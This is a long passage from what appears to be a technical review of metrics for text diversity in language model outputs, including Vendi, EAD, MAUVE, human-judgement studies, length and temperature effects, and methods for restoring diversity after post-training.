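### Distances and effective numbers

Embeddings are meant to solve this problem. If cos(i, j) is the cosine similarity of the embeddings of texts i and j, the mean pairwise distance of K texts is

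D = 1 − [2 / (K(K − 1))] · Σ cos(i, j)

where the sum runs over all pairs. This is the "semantic diversity" that Karouzos and colleagues tracked through the training of Olmo 3. As an average, it cannot show how the texts are arranged. A set with many exact copies can have the same mean distance as a set with none.

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), depends on the arrangement too. It applies the effective number, which ecologists use to count species, to similarities between texts. We put the similarities of all pairs in a K × K table, with 1s on the diagonal, and divide every entry by K. The eigenvalues λ of this table show how the collection's variation divides among independent directions. They are never negative and sum to 1, so we can treat them like topic shares:

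Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The score ranges from 1, when all texts are identical, to K, when all are unrelated. If the storyteller's ten stories were identical within each topic and unrelated across topics, the eigenvalues would be 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the Vendi score would again be 3.6. Unlike a count of topics, the Vendi score can be computed without labels.

Now suppose there are four texts, made up of two pairs of duplicates, with nothing in common between the pairs. Of the six possible comparisons, two have a distance of 0 and four have a distance of 1, so the mean distance is 4/6 ≈ 0.67. The eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, and the Vendi score is 2.

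Compare them with four texts in which every pair has a similarity of one third. Each distance is two thirds, so the mean is again 0.67. But the eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, which gives an entropy of

½ ln 2 + 3 · (1/6) ln 6 ≈ 0.347 + 0.896 = 1.243

and a Vendi score of e^1.243 ≈ 3.5. No set of four texts with the same mean distance can score higher.

The table adds two extreme cases and counts groups of texts. Two texts belong to the same group if their similarity exceeds a threshold.

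| Four texts | Mean distance | Vendi score | Groups, threshold 0.5 | Groups, threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two identical pairs | 0.67 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All pairs one-third similar | 0.67 | 3.5 | 4 | 1 |
| All unrelated | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The mean distance measures how different two randomly chosen texts are on average. The Vendi score is a better guide to how many texts a developer would have left after removing duplicates, which is two for the two pairs and four for the evenly spaced set. Self-BLEU is 1 for the two pairs, the same as for four copies of one text, because every text has an exact copy among the others.

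Mean distance also has little room to rise once most texts are unrelated. In *emb-diversity*, a paper on a software tool with 22 embedding-based measures, Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (July 2026) built collections of 1,000 short passages from one to four sources. With news alone, the mean distance was 0.81 and the Vendi score was 90. With research abstracts, GitHub text and YouTube text added, they were 0.95 and 203. Both rose with each added source, but the mean distance had nearly reached its ceiling. Graph entropy, the tool's third default measure, fell slightly when the abstracts were added.

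The Vendi score should not be read as a literal count of distinct items. Su and colleagues also applied it to 327 recorded sentences, using embeddings of the speaker's voice. The score was 12.6 with two speakers and 26.5 with five. It was higher with more speakers, as it should be, but nobody could infer the number of speakers from it, because recordings of the same voice also differ from one another.

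### Contradictions, clusters and labels

Embeddings may place "The captain forgave his brother" close to "The captain never forgave his brother". A natural language inference (NLI) model is a classifier that estimates whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each pair of answers, Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from that of implication, and average the result over both orders to get sᵢⱼ. The diversity score is then

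D_NLI = 1 − [2 / (K(K − 1))] · Σ sᵢⱼ

The diversity score based on natural language inference (NLI) is near 0 if the answers imply each other, near 1 if they are neutral, and above 1 if contradictions outweigh implications. Because NLI models are trained on single sentences, the measure compares the first sentence of one answer with the first of the other, the second with the second, and so on. An extra sentence at the start of one story would misalign all the later comparisons. Contradiction also means less in fiction, because two stories need not describe the same events.

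Another approach sorts the texts into categories and computes the effective number of categories from their shares. The result is easy to interpret, but it depends on how the categories are chosen. If a labeller split each of the storyteller's four topics into five equally common subtopics, the effective number would rise from 3.6 to 18 without any change in the stories.

Labelling errors can also inflate measured diversity. If a model writes only about sea voyages, and the labeller gets 75% of the stories right and spreads the rest evenly over five wrong topics, the effective number of topics will be 2.6 instead of 1. The labellers in Kwon and Zou's topic study agreed on roughly three quarters of the texts, so errors on this scale are plausible, although disagreement between two labellers is not the same as an error rate.

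Clustering algorithms don't need a labeller, but they do need a threshold or a number of clusters, and they may find groups where none exist. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, tried three common algorithms on embeddings of synthetic math problems and found no well-separated clusters. One of the three, k-means, divides any collection into as many groups as the user requests, so a cluster count for those problems would mostly reflect the settings.

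### Richer wording and narrower meaning

In the Olmo 3 experiments, the measures disagree most on stories. The table compares the base model with the final Think model on 16 stories per prompt.

| Measure | Base | Think |
|---|---|---|
| EAD | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Vendi score (maximum 16) | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| NLI score | 1.16 | 1.12 |

On stories, the most extreme case, EAD more than tripled, while embedding distance fell by nearly two thirds and the NLI score hardly changed. Think's embedding distance was below the base model's on all 15 tasks, but its EAD was higher on ten of them, including contested questions and news summaries. Both measures fell on school word problems and short programming tasks.

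Karouzos and colleagues conclude that aligned models use varied wording to express the same content. Their results fit that conclusion, but EAD pools the words of all 16 stories, so it mixes repetition within a story with repetition between stories. A base model that keeps repeating one sentence within a story will have a lower EAD even when none of its stories resemble each other, and a model with a large vocabulary can have a higher EAD while telling the same story 16 times.

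Individual texts by aligned models tend to have rich vocabularies. In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis, 2025), 240 people and four versions of ChatGPT, up to 4.5, wrote essays on whether broad knowledge is better than specialization, with 30 essays from each version. The models' essays scored higher than the human ones on all six measures, which included the number of different words, the share of different words in each 50-word stretch, and the spacing between repetitions. Each score covers a single essay, so a model's 30 essays could all make the same argument and still score high.

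The EAD formula may also exaggerate the reversal. Karouzos and colleagues apply it to sequences of one to five tokens but always set V to the number of single tokens. Far more five-token sequences are possible, so the formula overestimates how many repeats would occur by chance. With V = 100,000 and no repeated sequences, the score would be 1.05 for 10,000 sequences and 1.58 for 100,000, which is why they cap it at 1. Longer output can therefore score higher merely because it is longer. Their length check does not rule this out, because it compares average lengths across tasks rather than between the base model's stories and Think's, and it uses embedding distance instead of EAD.

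The Vendi score adds little evidence here for a loss of diversity in meaning because, as Karouzos and colleagues point out, it uses the same similarities as the mean distance. If all 16 stories were equally distant from one another, a mean distance of 0.20 would imply a Vendi score of about 2.7, close to the reported 2.6. For the base model, the same calculation gives 7.9, but the reported score is 6.9, which suggests that some of its stories were clustered.

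### The same essays under two embedding models

An embedding represents whatever its developers trained it to represent. Su and colleagues applied the same measures to 826 essays by people and 826 by language models on the same set of questions, once with an embedding model for meaning and once with one for writing style.

| Measure | Meaning: human | Meaning: model | Style: human | Style: model |
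|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi score | 89.0 | 83.8 | 3.3 | 1.57 |
| Mean distance | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.348 | 0.089 |

The two collections are almost equally varied in meaning, but the human essays are on average about four times as far apart in style. A researcher who used only the default semantic model would have found almost no narrowing.

The match in semantic scores may not mean that the models' arguments are as varied as the human ones. Both collections answer the same questions, and essays on different questions differ in subject whoever writes them, so much of the measured variety comes from the questions. Kirk and colleagues call this diversity across prompts. Even if the models had given the same argument every time for each question, their semantic scores might still have been close to the human ones. The questions don't add to stylistic variety in the same way, since a question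 about schools and a question about taxes call for much the same kind of prose.

Scores for meaning and style are also not comparable, because each embedding model spreads texts out to a different degree. For example, a Vendi score of 89 for meaning and 3.3 for style does not show that people vary more in what they say than in how they say it. Embedding models also have a maximum input length and usually ignore any text beyond it, unless the user splits the text into parts.

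### How length distorts the scores

Length affects more than distinct-n. In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-2-7B write very short stories that had to include three given words. Longer stories had lower entropy, which the paper computed from the model's own predictions to measure diversity. They also received lower quality scores from ArmoRM, a reward model.

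A diversity metric's bias toward short text matters most when developers use the metric to choose training data. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) builds preference pairs in which the chosen answer is the more diverse one. When Deshpande and colleagues applied it to their stories, the chosen story was on average 50 words shorter than the rejected one. Without any filtering, the average difference was less than one word. A model trained on the DivPO pairs could learn to write less, and its score on the same metric would then improve.

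Other measures favour longer stories. One is divergent semantic integration (DSI), which averages the distances between the embeddings of the words in a text. Two researchers comparing a terse model with a wordy one could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one used entropy and the other DSI.

To correct for length, Deshpande and colleagues compare each story only with others of the same length. They sorted 800,000 stories by word count and, for each length, recorded the scores that divide the stories into ten equal groups. A new story's diversity decile, from 0 to 9, is the group its score falls into among stories with the same word count. The change in the average decile after training shows whether the model's stories have become more diverse for their length. This method can be applied to any score, but it doesn't fix the score's other defects. Most of the scores they adjusted measure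 vocabulary within a single story, so a model that wrote the same story every time could stay in the top decile if that story had a varied vocabulary.

### Temperature and the number of texts

Sampling settings also affect the measures unequally. Karouzos and colleagues compared the Olmo 3 base model's scores at their usual settings with its scores at a temperature of 1. At the usual settings, EAD was on average 18% lower, embedding distance 11% lower and the NLI score 3% lower. For stories, EAD was a third lower (0.23 against 0.36), while embedding distance was only 8% lower. The change of settings does not explain the reversal, since even 0.36 is far below Think's 0.80. However, it affects EAD enough that comparing scores from two papers is unsafe unless both used the same settings.

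Some measures also depend on the number of texts. If every pair in a collection has a similarity of 0.5, the mean distance is 0.5 however many texts there are, but the Vendi score rises from 2.9 for four texts to 7.1 for 16 and about 19 for 100. The Vendi score of 89 for 826 essays therefore cannot be compared with the score of 6.9 for 16 stories. Distinct-n falls as a collection grows, because a larger collection repeats more words, while near-duplicate rates rise.

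Computing time limits which measures are practical for large datasets. Computing an exact Vendi score generally takes time proportional to the cube of the number of texts, according to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), so ten times as many texts can take a thousand times as long. Researchers may have to work with samples, and should then use the same sample size for every collection they compare.

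### Comparing with a reference collection

All the measures so far would give a high score to random strings of words. Counting only correct answers or working programs avoids this, but stories have no correct answer. An alternative is to compare a model's texts with a collection that has the right kind of variety, usually one written by people.

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, start from two ways in which a model's distribution Q can differ from the human distribution P. The model may write text that people would not, or it may fail to write text that people would. The KL divergence from one distribution to the other would measure each error, but it becomes infinite when a text is possible under one distribution and impossible under the other. MAUVE therefore compares both with a mixture, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the points

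( exp(−c · KL(Q‖R)), exp(−c · KL(P‖R)) )

trace a curve, where c is a scaling constant. MAUVE is the area under this curve. It is 1 if the distributions are identical and approaches 0 as they separate. Since nobody can list the probabilities of all possible texts, the program embeds samples from both sources, clusters them together, and compares the shares in each cluster.

A single number cannot show whether a model leaves out some kinds of human text or adds text that humans would not write. Suppose that human stories divide evenly among four topics. One model splits its output evenly between two of those topics, while another splits its output evenly among all four topics and four kinds of nonsense. Both models get exactly the same MAUVE score because MAUVE treats the two errors symmetrically, even though only the first model has collapsed.

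Wang, Manole and colleagues separate the errors. Their method, published in July 2026, first measures how far each evaluated text is from the nearest reference text. Let F₀ be the average of these distances. It then finds W, the lowest average distance over which one could move the evaluated texts so that they match the whole reference collection, with the right share at every point. Dividing by κ, the average distance between two random draws from the reference, gives

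fidelity = exp(−F₀ / κ)

diversity = exp(−(W − F₀) / κ)

The product of the two scores is exp(−W/κ), which measures the total mismatch. If the evaluated texts are spread over the reference in the right proportions, moving each to its nearest reference text is enough to match the reference distribution, so W equals F₀ and diversity is 1.

If four equally common reference stories are each at a distance of 1 from the others, two random draws pick the same story a quarter of the time, so κ = 0.75. A model that writes only perfect copies of one of them, the sea voyage, has F₀ = 0 and a fidelity of 1. Three quarters of its output would have to move a distance of 1 to match the references, so W = 0.75 and diversity is e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37. Another model writes a poor version of each of the four stories, every one at a distance of 0.75 from its original and farther from the rest. It has F₀ = W = 0.75, a fidelity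 of 0.37 and a diversity of 1. The total, W, is the same for both models, but the first has a lower diversity score because it writes only one of the four stories.

To test this on real text, the researchers built ten collections from research papers and Wikipedia articles, each with ten subject categories, and evaluated subsets covering one to ten categories. The diversity score rose with the number of categories in all ten collections. Fidelity, which should have stayed level, had a statistically significant trend in only two.

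They also tested the scores on seven synthetic datasets of school math problems. For each dataset, GPT-4.1 wrote variants of between 0.1% and 10% of the problems in a human-written training set, with more variants per problem when there were fewer originals, so that the datasets were similar in size. They then trained a small Llama model on each. Its accuracy on real test problems correlated almost perfectly with the diversity score (r = 0.97), while the correlation with fidelity was negative and not significant. However, the seven datasets were built in order of increasing variety, so any score that rose at each step would correlate strongly with accuracy. The test shows that the measure detects a difference too subtle for clustering, but not that it predicts accuracy better than the Vendi score would.

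The choice of reference influenced even this result. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite every problem in the training set once and used the rewrites as the reference. Synthetic problems differ in style from human-written ones, so using the original problems would have mixed that difference with the lack of variety in the scores. No such complete set exists for "Write a story". If the reference lacks a subject, a good story on it would count against fidelity, and the subject could disappear from a model's output without lowering its diversity score.

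## How human judgements of diversity compare with the metrics

Researchers need human judgements to check whether a diversity score captures what readers notice, and the result depends on the question they ask. Some ask people to rate the variety of a set of texts. Others show two texts and ask whether they give essentially the same answer, or show three stories and ask which of the first two is more similar to the third.

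### What people are asked

Readers can rate the diversity of a whole set with one question, but they differ on what a 3 out of 5 means, and a single number doesn't show whether the set contains two exact copies or five stories that are all slightly alike. Questions about pairs are more concrete, but a set of five texts has 10 pairs and a set of ten has 45. Asking which of two stories is closer to a third requires no scale. However, readers must choose one even if neither resembles the third, so their answers show only relative similarity.

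*NoveltyBench* (2025), a benchmark of prompts with many acceptable answers, relies on human judgements of whether two answers are equivalent. Its developers trained a classifier on these judgements, and a program uses it to sort a model's answers into groups and count the groups. Occasional errors by such a classifier can add up. If it wrongly separated equivalent answers one time in ten, and the program compared each new answer with one member of each existing group, ten versions of a single idea would end up in two or more groups 61% of the time.

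Judgements of sameness can also contradict one another. A reader might say that "time is a river" is the same metaphor as "time is a river that carves canyons", and that the latter is the same as "time is a sculptor of canyons", but that the first and third are different. The number of distinct metaphors then depends on which pair the reader compares first.

People's ratings of diversity also tend to reflect quality. In pilot tests with graduate students, Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, found that people gave low diversity ratings to sets that were varied but badly written. In the main study, each rater therefore wrote an answer to the prompt and judged the quality of one answer in the set, then rated the set's diversity with an instruction to ignore quality. The pilots also showed that people struggle to rate sets of more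 than ten answers.

This bias is a particular problem for research on diversity collapse, because post-training can make texts both better and more alike. Raters who give a base model's stories lower diversity scores because the writing is clumsy will underestimate how much variety post-training removed. Their preference for familiar text could add to the error.

### A test with a known answer

Researchers usually validate a measure of text quality by comparing it with human ratings, which assumes that the ratings are right. Tevet and Berant instead created sets of texts whose diversity they controlled, and tested both people and metrics on whether they could detect the differences.

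One test varied the temperature of 2019 language models from 0.2 to 1.2 as they wrote endings for short stories, replies to Reddit comments, and continuations of three-word openings. In the other test, crowd workers wrote five answers to a prompt, making them as different as possible, then picked one and rephrased it five times. The rephrased sets vary in wording but repeat one idea. For the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", one such set includes "Not much.", "It was pretty dull." and "Very little, it was uneventful."

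Ten people rated each set from 1 to 5. The table shows each score's rank correlation with temperature in the first test and with the number of ideas in the set (five or one) in the second.

| Score | Temperature: endings | Replies | Openings | Content: endings | Replies | Openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Sentence-BERT (embeddings) | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
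| People | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Distinct-n tracks temperature better than people do, but it is poor at distinguishing a set of texts with five ideas from a set with one. People do this best, followed by the embedding model. Tevet and Berant infer that temperature mostly changes the form of a text rather than its meaning. The raters' bias towards quality may also help explain why they tracked temperature less well. One ending generated at a temperature of 1.1 was "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was", and a rater who gave sets with such endings lower diversity scores would seem insensitive to temperature.

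The correlations for content can't reach 1, because a set contains either five ideas or one. A rater who scored every varied set above every repetitive one, with no ties, would reach only about 0.87. The human result of 0.85 for story endings is therefore close to perfect, and with the best cut-off it corresponds to classifying 95% of the sets correctly. For Reddit replies, the average rating from ten people classified 81% of the sets correctly, and Sentence-BERT classified 79%.

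The rephrased sets also repeated more words than the varied ones, which is why distinct-n did better than chance. To remove this clue, the researchers selected 3,000 sets in which distinct-n did not correlate with content. On the Reddit replies in this harder collection, people scored 0.70 and Sentence-BERT scored 0.60. Embedding models have improved since 2020, so the gap may now be smaller.

People's ratings of a whole set of five texts tracked temperature better than their ratings of the similarity of every pair in the set (0.81 against 0.74), and cost about a third as much to collect. When people were asked to rate only diversity of form, their ratings still correlated with diversity of content, at 0.35 to 0.56. Either they could not ignore the meaning, or they noticed the remaining differences in wording.

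### Metrics checked against other metrics

Human ratings are expensive, so later evaluations have often judged metrics without them. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compares metrics with one another on news summaries by six models. The compression ratio, which is higher for more repetitive text, correlated strongly with most other measures of repeated wording, so reporting them all adds little. The paper recommends four scores: the compression ratio of the text, the compression ratio of its part-of-speech sequence, the repetition of long phrases across texts, and self-BLEU.

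It also recommends always reporting length. The compression ratio was 2.62 for full news articles, 2.37 for their first three sentences and 2.28 for the reference summaries. People wrote all three, but the longer texts contained more repetition to compress. BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual words, stayed between 0.67 and 0.70 for every human and model source, so it could hardly distinguish them.

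Agreement between metrics cannot show that they match what readers notice. Most of the strongly correlated metrics count repeated words, so they would all miss an idea repeated in different words. The paper also treats a metric as more useful if it scores human summaries as more varied than model summaries. Journalists probably do write more varied summaries, but this criterion assumes that human text is more varied, which researchers often use the metrics to test.

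In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) used a language model's ratings as the standard for diversity. The task was to write plausible sentences containing given words, such as "walk", "dog", "take", "park" and "couple". Three models wrote sets of four sentences for each group of words. The researchers then made some sets less varied by adding paraphrases, and others worse by requesting nonsense or shuffling words. GPT-4o rated each set five times, and the set with the higher average counted as more diverse. They used ratings because GPT-4o, when asked to choose between two sets directly, picked the second in 87% of cases, even when they swapped the order at random.

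Word-based metrics agreed with GPT-4o's judgements of diversity on well-written sets of texts but often failed on badly written ones, giving high scores even to randomly shuffled words. Embedding-based metrics did well on both. To check GPT-4o's judgements, five trained annotators compared 70 pairs of sets, and GPT-4o's choices matched theirs 80.6% of the time on average. But all 70 pairs were well written, so the check did not cover the badly written sets, where the two kinds of metric differed most. GPT-4o was also instructed not to count nonsense as diversity, so the word-based metrics' failure on nonsense partly reflects the researchers' definition of diversity.

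### Which of two stories is closer

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, June 2026) compared stories that models and people wrote from the same prompts. It used 44 prompts from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, with two human stories for each. Each human story had 200 to 300 words and at least 100 upvotes. The two stories for each prompt were posted within 15 minutes of each other, so one writer was unlikely to have copied from the other.

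Ten models then wrote two stories for each prompt. Four were frontier models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5), and three were open models of about 30 billion parameters from the Gemma, Olmo and Qwen families. The other three were the SFT, DPO and final versions of Olmo 3 7B Instruct. The researchers left out its base model, which did not write coherent stories.

Annotators read a reference story and two candidates, all written from the same prompt, and chose the candidate whose narrative was closer to the reference. One person in India and one in Nigeria judged each of 100 such triplets, which included human stories and stories by six of the models. The two judgements matched for 86 triplets, compared with about 50 expected from guessing.

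| Reference story | Candidates | Triplets | Candidate chosen more often | Annotators agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Same model, human | 7 | Same model, 100% | 100% |
| Model | Another model, human | 28 | Another model, 91% | 89% |
| Model | Same model, another model | 18 | Same model, 89% | 89% |
| Human | Another human, model | 11 | Model, 73% | 100% |
| Human | Two models | 11 | – | 73% |
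| Model | Two other models | 25 | – | 76% |

Even this small sample shows clearly that models' stories resemble one another more than they resemble human ones. It is less clear that a human story is closer to a model's story than to another person's. The model's story was judged closer in 8 of those 11 triplets, and guessing would produce at least 8 about 11% of the time.

To judge many more triplets, D K and Hatzel tried three automatic annotators. GPT-5 chose directly and agreed with the human annotators 81% of the time. A second method, which had GPT-5 extract each story's themes, actions and outcomes and then compared the embeddings of these, agreed 82% of the time. A small Qwen model trained on synthetic judgements reached 77%. No method could have exceeded 93%, because the two people disagreed on 14 triplets and any choice on those could match only one of them. When the reference was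 human and both candidates came from models, the embedding method and the small model agreed with people only half the time, no better than guessing.

The researchers used the embedding method on 53,240 triplets to find which of two candidate stories was closer to a reference story. When a model wrote the reference, a human candidate was closer in 9% to 17% of its comparisons. When a human wrote the reference, the other human story was closer in 31%. For most of the frontier and 30-billion-parameter models, the same model's other story was closer in 80% to 90%.

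A human story can be closer to a model's story than to another person's, even if the model imitates nobody. Suppose human stories all lie at a distance of 1 from a common centre, each in a direction at right angles to the others, and a model always writes the story at the centre. Every human story is then 1 away from the model's story but √2 ≈ 1.41 away from any other human story.

D K and Hatzel similarly conclude that models converge on a generic "mean" narrative as they grow and receive more post-training. In separate tests that kept only GPT-5's most confident judgements, the second human story won 7% of its comparisons against frontier models, 22% against the 30-billion-parameter models and 50% against the Olmo 7B versions. These groups differ in developer and training data as well as size, so the trend does not isolate the effect of scale. The three Olmo versions are a better test of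 post-training. Of these, the SFT version repeated itself least, which fits the earlier finding that DPO removes some of the remaining variety on the Instruct route.

The comparison within models is somewhat unfair because a model's two stories come from one source, while the two human stories come from different people. Two stories by the same person might also be alike. The comparison between models avoids this problem, and the annotators still almost always judged stories from two different models to be more alike than a model's story and a person's.

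### Agreement among judges, embeddings and word counts

Without human labels, researchers can only check whether automatic judges agree with each other. Chen, He and colleagues did this in *One Model, Many Modes* (November 2026), using prompts from sources including NoveltyBench and Jiang and colleagues' collection. In one test, five language models rated the diversity of 95 sets of ten answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was higher for single answers, at 0.59 for quality and 0.65 for novelty.

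All five judges gave the same diversity score to only 5% of the sets. Gemini 3 Flash agreed least with the others and scored sets 0.6 to 1.2 points higher on average. It was also the judge used for the paper's main results, and the authors warn readers to treat its absolute diversity scores with care.

Chen and colleagues also compared Gemini's ratings of 5,809 sets of ten answers with embedding distance and a measure of overlapping word sequences. The table shows the rank correlations for diversity, first across individual sets and then across the averages for 60 combinations of model, dataset and sampling method.

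| Pair of measures | Single sets | Averages |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and embeddings | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Judge and word sequences | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Embeddings and word sequences | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Each measure gave almost the same results on either half of the prompts, so random noise does not explain why the averages disagree. The measures consistently respond to somewhat different properties. For example, the word-sequence score is already near its maximum for sets that Gemini rates 2 or 3, so it barely distinguishes moderate from great variety.

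Chen and colleagues conclude that comparisons between sampling methods hold regardless of the kind of measure. That seems too strong for diversity, because two measures that ranked the same five methods put about two in ten pairs of methods in opposite orders. The conclusion is safer for large differences between methods than for small ones.

### Patterns that the usual metrics miss

Word-based and embedding-based metrics can both miss the same loss of diversity. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, examines the emotional arc and type of opening in creative writing. It reports that diversity in both collapsed even in models post-trained with methods designed to preserve it. Earlier work had judged those methods by word-based and embedding-based metrics. The paper's preliminary explanation is that training amplifies preferences implicit in the reward.

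The usual metrics could miss this. Suppose the storyteller keeps its four topics but always opens with the weather and moves from grief to hope. The effective number of topics is still 3.6, and the stories share few words, but the effective number of emotional arcs is 1. Someone who read five of the stories would probably notice that they open the same way and follow the same arc.

Measuring such patterns requires labels, and the labels can strongly affect the result. Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, studied 51,240 stories that five models had written for the same 10,248 prompts. An existing dataset, StoryScope, describes each story by features such as who narrates it and how fully the plot is resolved. Payam calculated the average distance between two models' stories for the same prompt, D_same, and for different prompts with similar content,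 D_matched. The convergence index is

(D_matched − D_same) / D_matched

The main result was an index of 0.41, where 0 would mean that stories sharing a prompt are no more alike than stories from different prompts. For the 690 prompts that had an especially similar counterpart, the index was only 0.25 when Payam compared each with its closest match. The choice of comparison prompts may therefore matter a great deal, although these 690 prompts may also differ from the rest.

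Payam then reviewed the labels of 14 features in 400 stories, starting from an AI system's suggestions. For the same stories and features, the index was 0.38 with StoryScope's labels and 0.19 with the reviewed ones. The two sets of labels matched in 86% of stories on the narrator's grammatical person, but in only 29% on whether the protagonist takes the initiative.

The index is lower with the reviewed labels, but this does not show that the StoryScope labels exaggerated the convergence. With the reviewed labels, D_same rose from 0.138 to 0.320 and D_matched from 0.253 to 0.404, so the gap between them shrank only from 0.115 to 0.084. Random labelling errors tend to increase both distances, which lowers the index even if the stories are equally alike. With only one reviewer, there is no way to tell which labels are better. The study also has no human stories written from the same prompts.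 People who share a prompt would presumably write more similar stories too, so a positive index alone is not evidence of diversity collapse.

### Whether people are a gold standard

Readers disagree with one another, compare only a few texts at a time and cannot read a corpus of a million stories, so their judgements are not automatically a better standard than an embedding model's. Tevet and Berant's content test could check human ratings for accuracy because the researchers knew which sets repeated one idea. The results show that people can detect this kind of repetition well, though not perfectly.

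Averaging ratings from many readers reduces the effect of carelessness and chance, but it doesn't resolve disagreement about what counts as the same. If one reader compares plots and another compares themes, their average rating measures neither plot nor theme, so researchers should ask about each separately.

Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgements for each of 750 answers and 500 pairs of answers to open-ended requests, 31,250 in total. The annotators rated quality and preference rather than diversity, so the data cannot validate a diversity metric. They often disagreed about which answer was better, and for some pairs the votes were spread almost evenly over the options. Such disagreement is a reason to want variety, since a model that always gives one of two such answers will disappoint many of its users.

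Jiang and colleagues also compared the average human ratings with scores from language models, reward models and model judges. The correlations were lower for answers of similar quality and for answers that divided the annotators. They conclude that the automatic scores are poorly calibrated in these cases, but some of the drop is to be expected for answers of similar quality. If a judge's score is the true quality plus an error that varies as much as quality does, its correlation with quality is 0.71. Among answers whose quality varies half as much, the same errors would reduce the correlation to 0.45. Even so, a judge that cannot rank good answers reliably is a problem for any diversity measure that multiplies variety by judged quality, as Shypula and colleagues' measure does.

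A reader can estimate how repetitive a corpus is by judging a random sample of pairs of texts. Suppose a reader judges 400 pairs and finds that 30% share an idea. The estimated chance that two texts share an idea would then be 30%, with a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, whether the corpus contains ten thousand texts or a million. The inverse Simpson index would be about 3.3.

Random pairs are much less useful when repetition is rare. If 10,000 texts are spread evenly over 1,000 ideas, each idea occurs ten times, but only about one pair in 1,000 matches. A random sample of 400 pairs has a 67% chance of containing no match. In such a corpus, a program has to find likely duplicates for people to check, and people also have to check some pairs that the program did not flag.

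### Which claims need human checks

Some claims about diversity can be checked without human judges. Simple counts show how many stories contain "lighthouse" or how often a model answers "California". Programs can test whether a simulated die is fair or whether two pieces of code behave alike. Testing a classifier on real examples shows whether training it on varied synthetic data improved it.

Claims that texts share an idea, a plot or an argument need human checks, at least on a sample. This includes the conclusion that aligned models express the same content in richer wording. A near-duplicate rate based on a similarity threshold of 0.85 also needs checking, because two exam questions with that similarity may not seem as alike to a reader as two packaging ideas with the same similarity. To check the threshold, people would have to label pairs at several levels of similarity in each domain.

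Claims about how texts feel to read, such as whether a post-trained model's stories are flat, depend on readers most of all.

The size of a difference also affects how much checking it needs. In Olmo 3's stories, the average embedding distance fell by nearly two thirds from the base model to Think. A change that large is unlikely to come only from the choice of embedding model, although readers would still have to identify what kind of variety disappeared. But no reader could be expected to notice the 0.001 gap in semantic diversity between RLOO and one version of MARA.

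## Ways to restore diversity and what they reveal about its causes

Each attempt to restore diversity also tests an explanation of why it fell. If post-training only sharpened the probability distribution over each next token, sampling at a higher temperature should restore diversity. If it made a few answers the default but the model can still produce others, a different prompt should elicit them. If the training data or the reward caused the loss, changing them should prevent it. An increase in diversity isn't enough to confirm any of these explanations, because outputs can also become more varied when their quality falls.

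### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities for every token, but often only a few tokens decide what a text is about. Suppose that after post-training the storyteller has a 99.8% chance of starting a sea voyage and a 0.1% chance of starting a fox story, and that 100,000 nonsensical tokens share the last 0.1% equally. At T = 1.5, the chance of a fox story rises to only 0.7%, while the chance of a nonsensical token rises to 32%. The text becomes incoherent before its subject changes, much as Janus found with text-davinci-002.

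Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, then asked it 200 times at a temperature of 1. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so the instruction did affect its answers. Across several target distributions, the gap between the scores of the two leading tokens ranged from 3.75 to more than 16 nats. Turning a gap of 14 nats into odds of 70 to 30 would take a temperature of 14/ln(70/30) ≈ 17, but the model's interface allows at most 2, which would still leave odds of about 1,100 to 1.

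Raising the temperature has a similar limit for stories. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, sampled stories at temperatures from 0.6 to 1.1 from small models that had undergone supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Higher temperatures lowered the stories' judged quality, and beyond a certain point further increases added no diversity.

These failures count against the idea that post-training merely acts like a lower sampling temperature. They don't refute the typicality argument, in which training raises the probabilities of whole answers to a power. Raising the temperature flattens the distribution at each token, which does not reverse that change because a token's probability is a sum over all the answers that continue from it.

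One can also raise the temperature only for the step where the model chooses an idea. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes a method in which the model writes a plan at a temperature of 1.2, and a second call turns the plan into a full answer at the default temperature. The variety comes from the plans, and the prose stays readable. But a temperature of 1.2 won't help either if the model nearly always plans the same thing, such as a sea voyage.

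### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling leaves the temperature alone and changes the request. Its premise is that a collapsed model gives the most likely response to whatever prompt it receives. The most likely response to a request for one joke is a particular joke. The most likely response to a request for five jokes is a list, and a list has to contain different jokes. The procedure has four steps:

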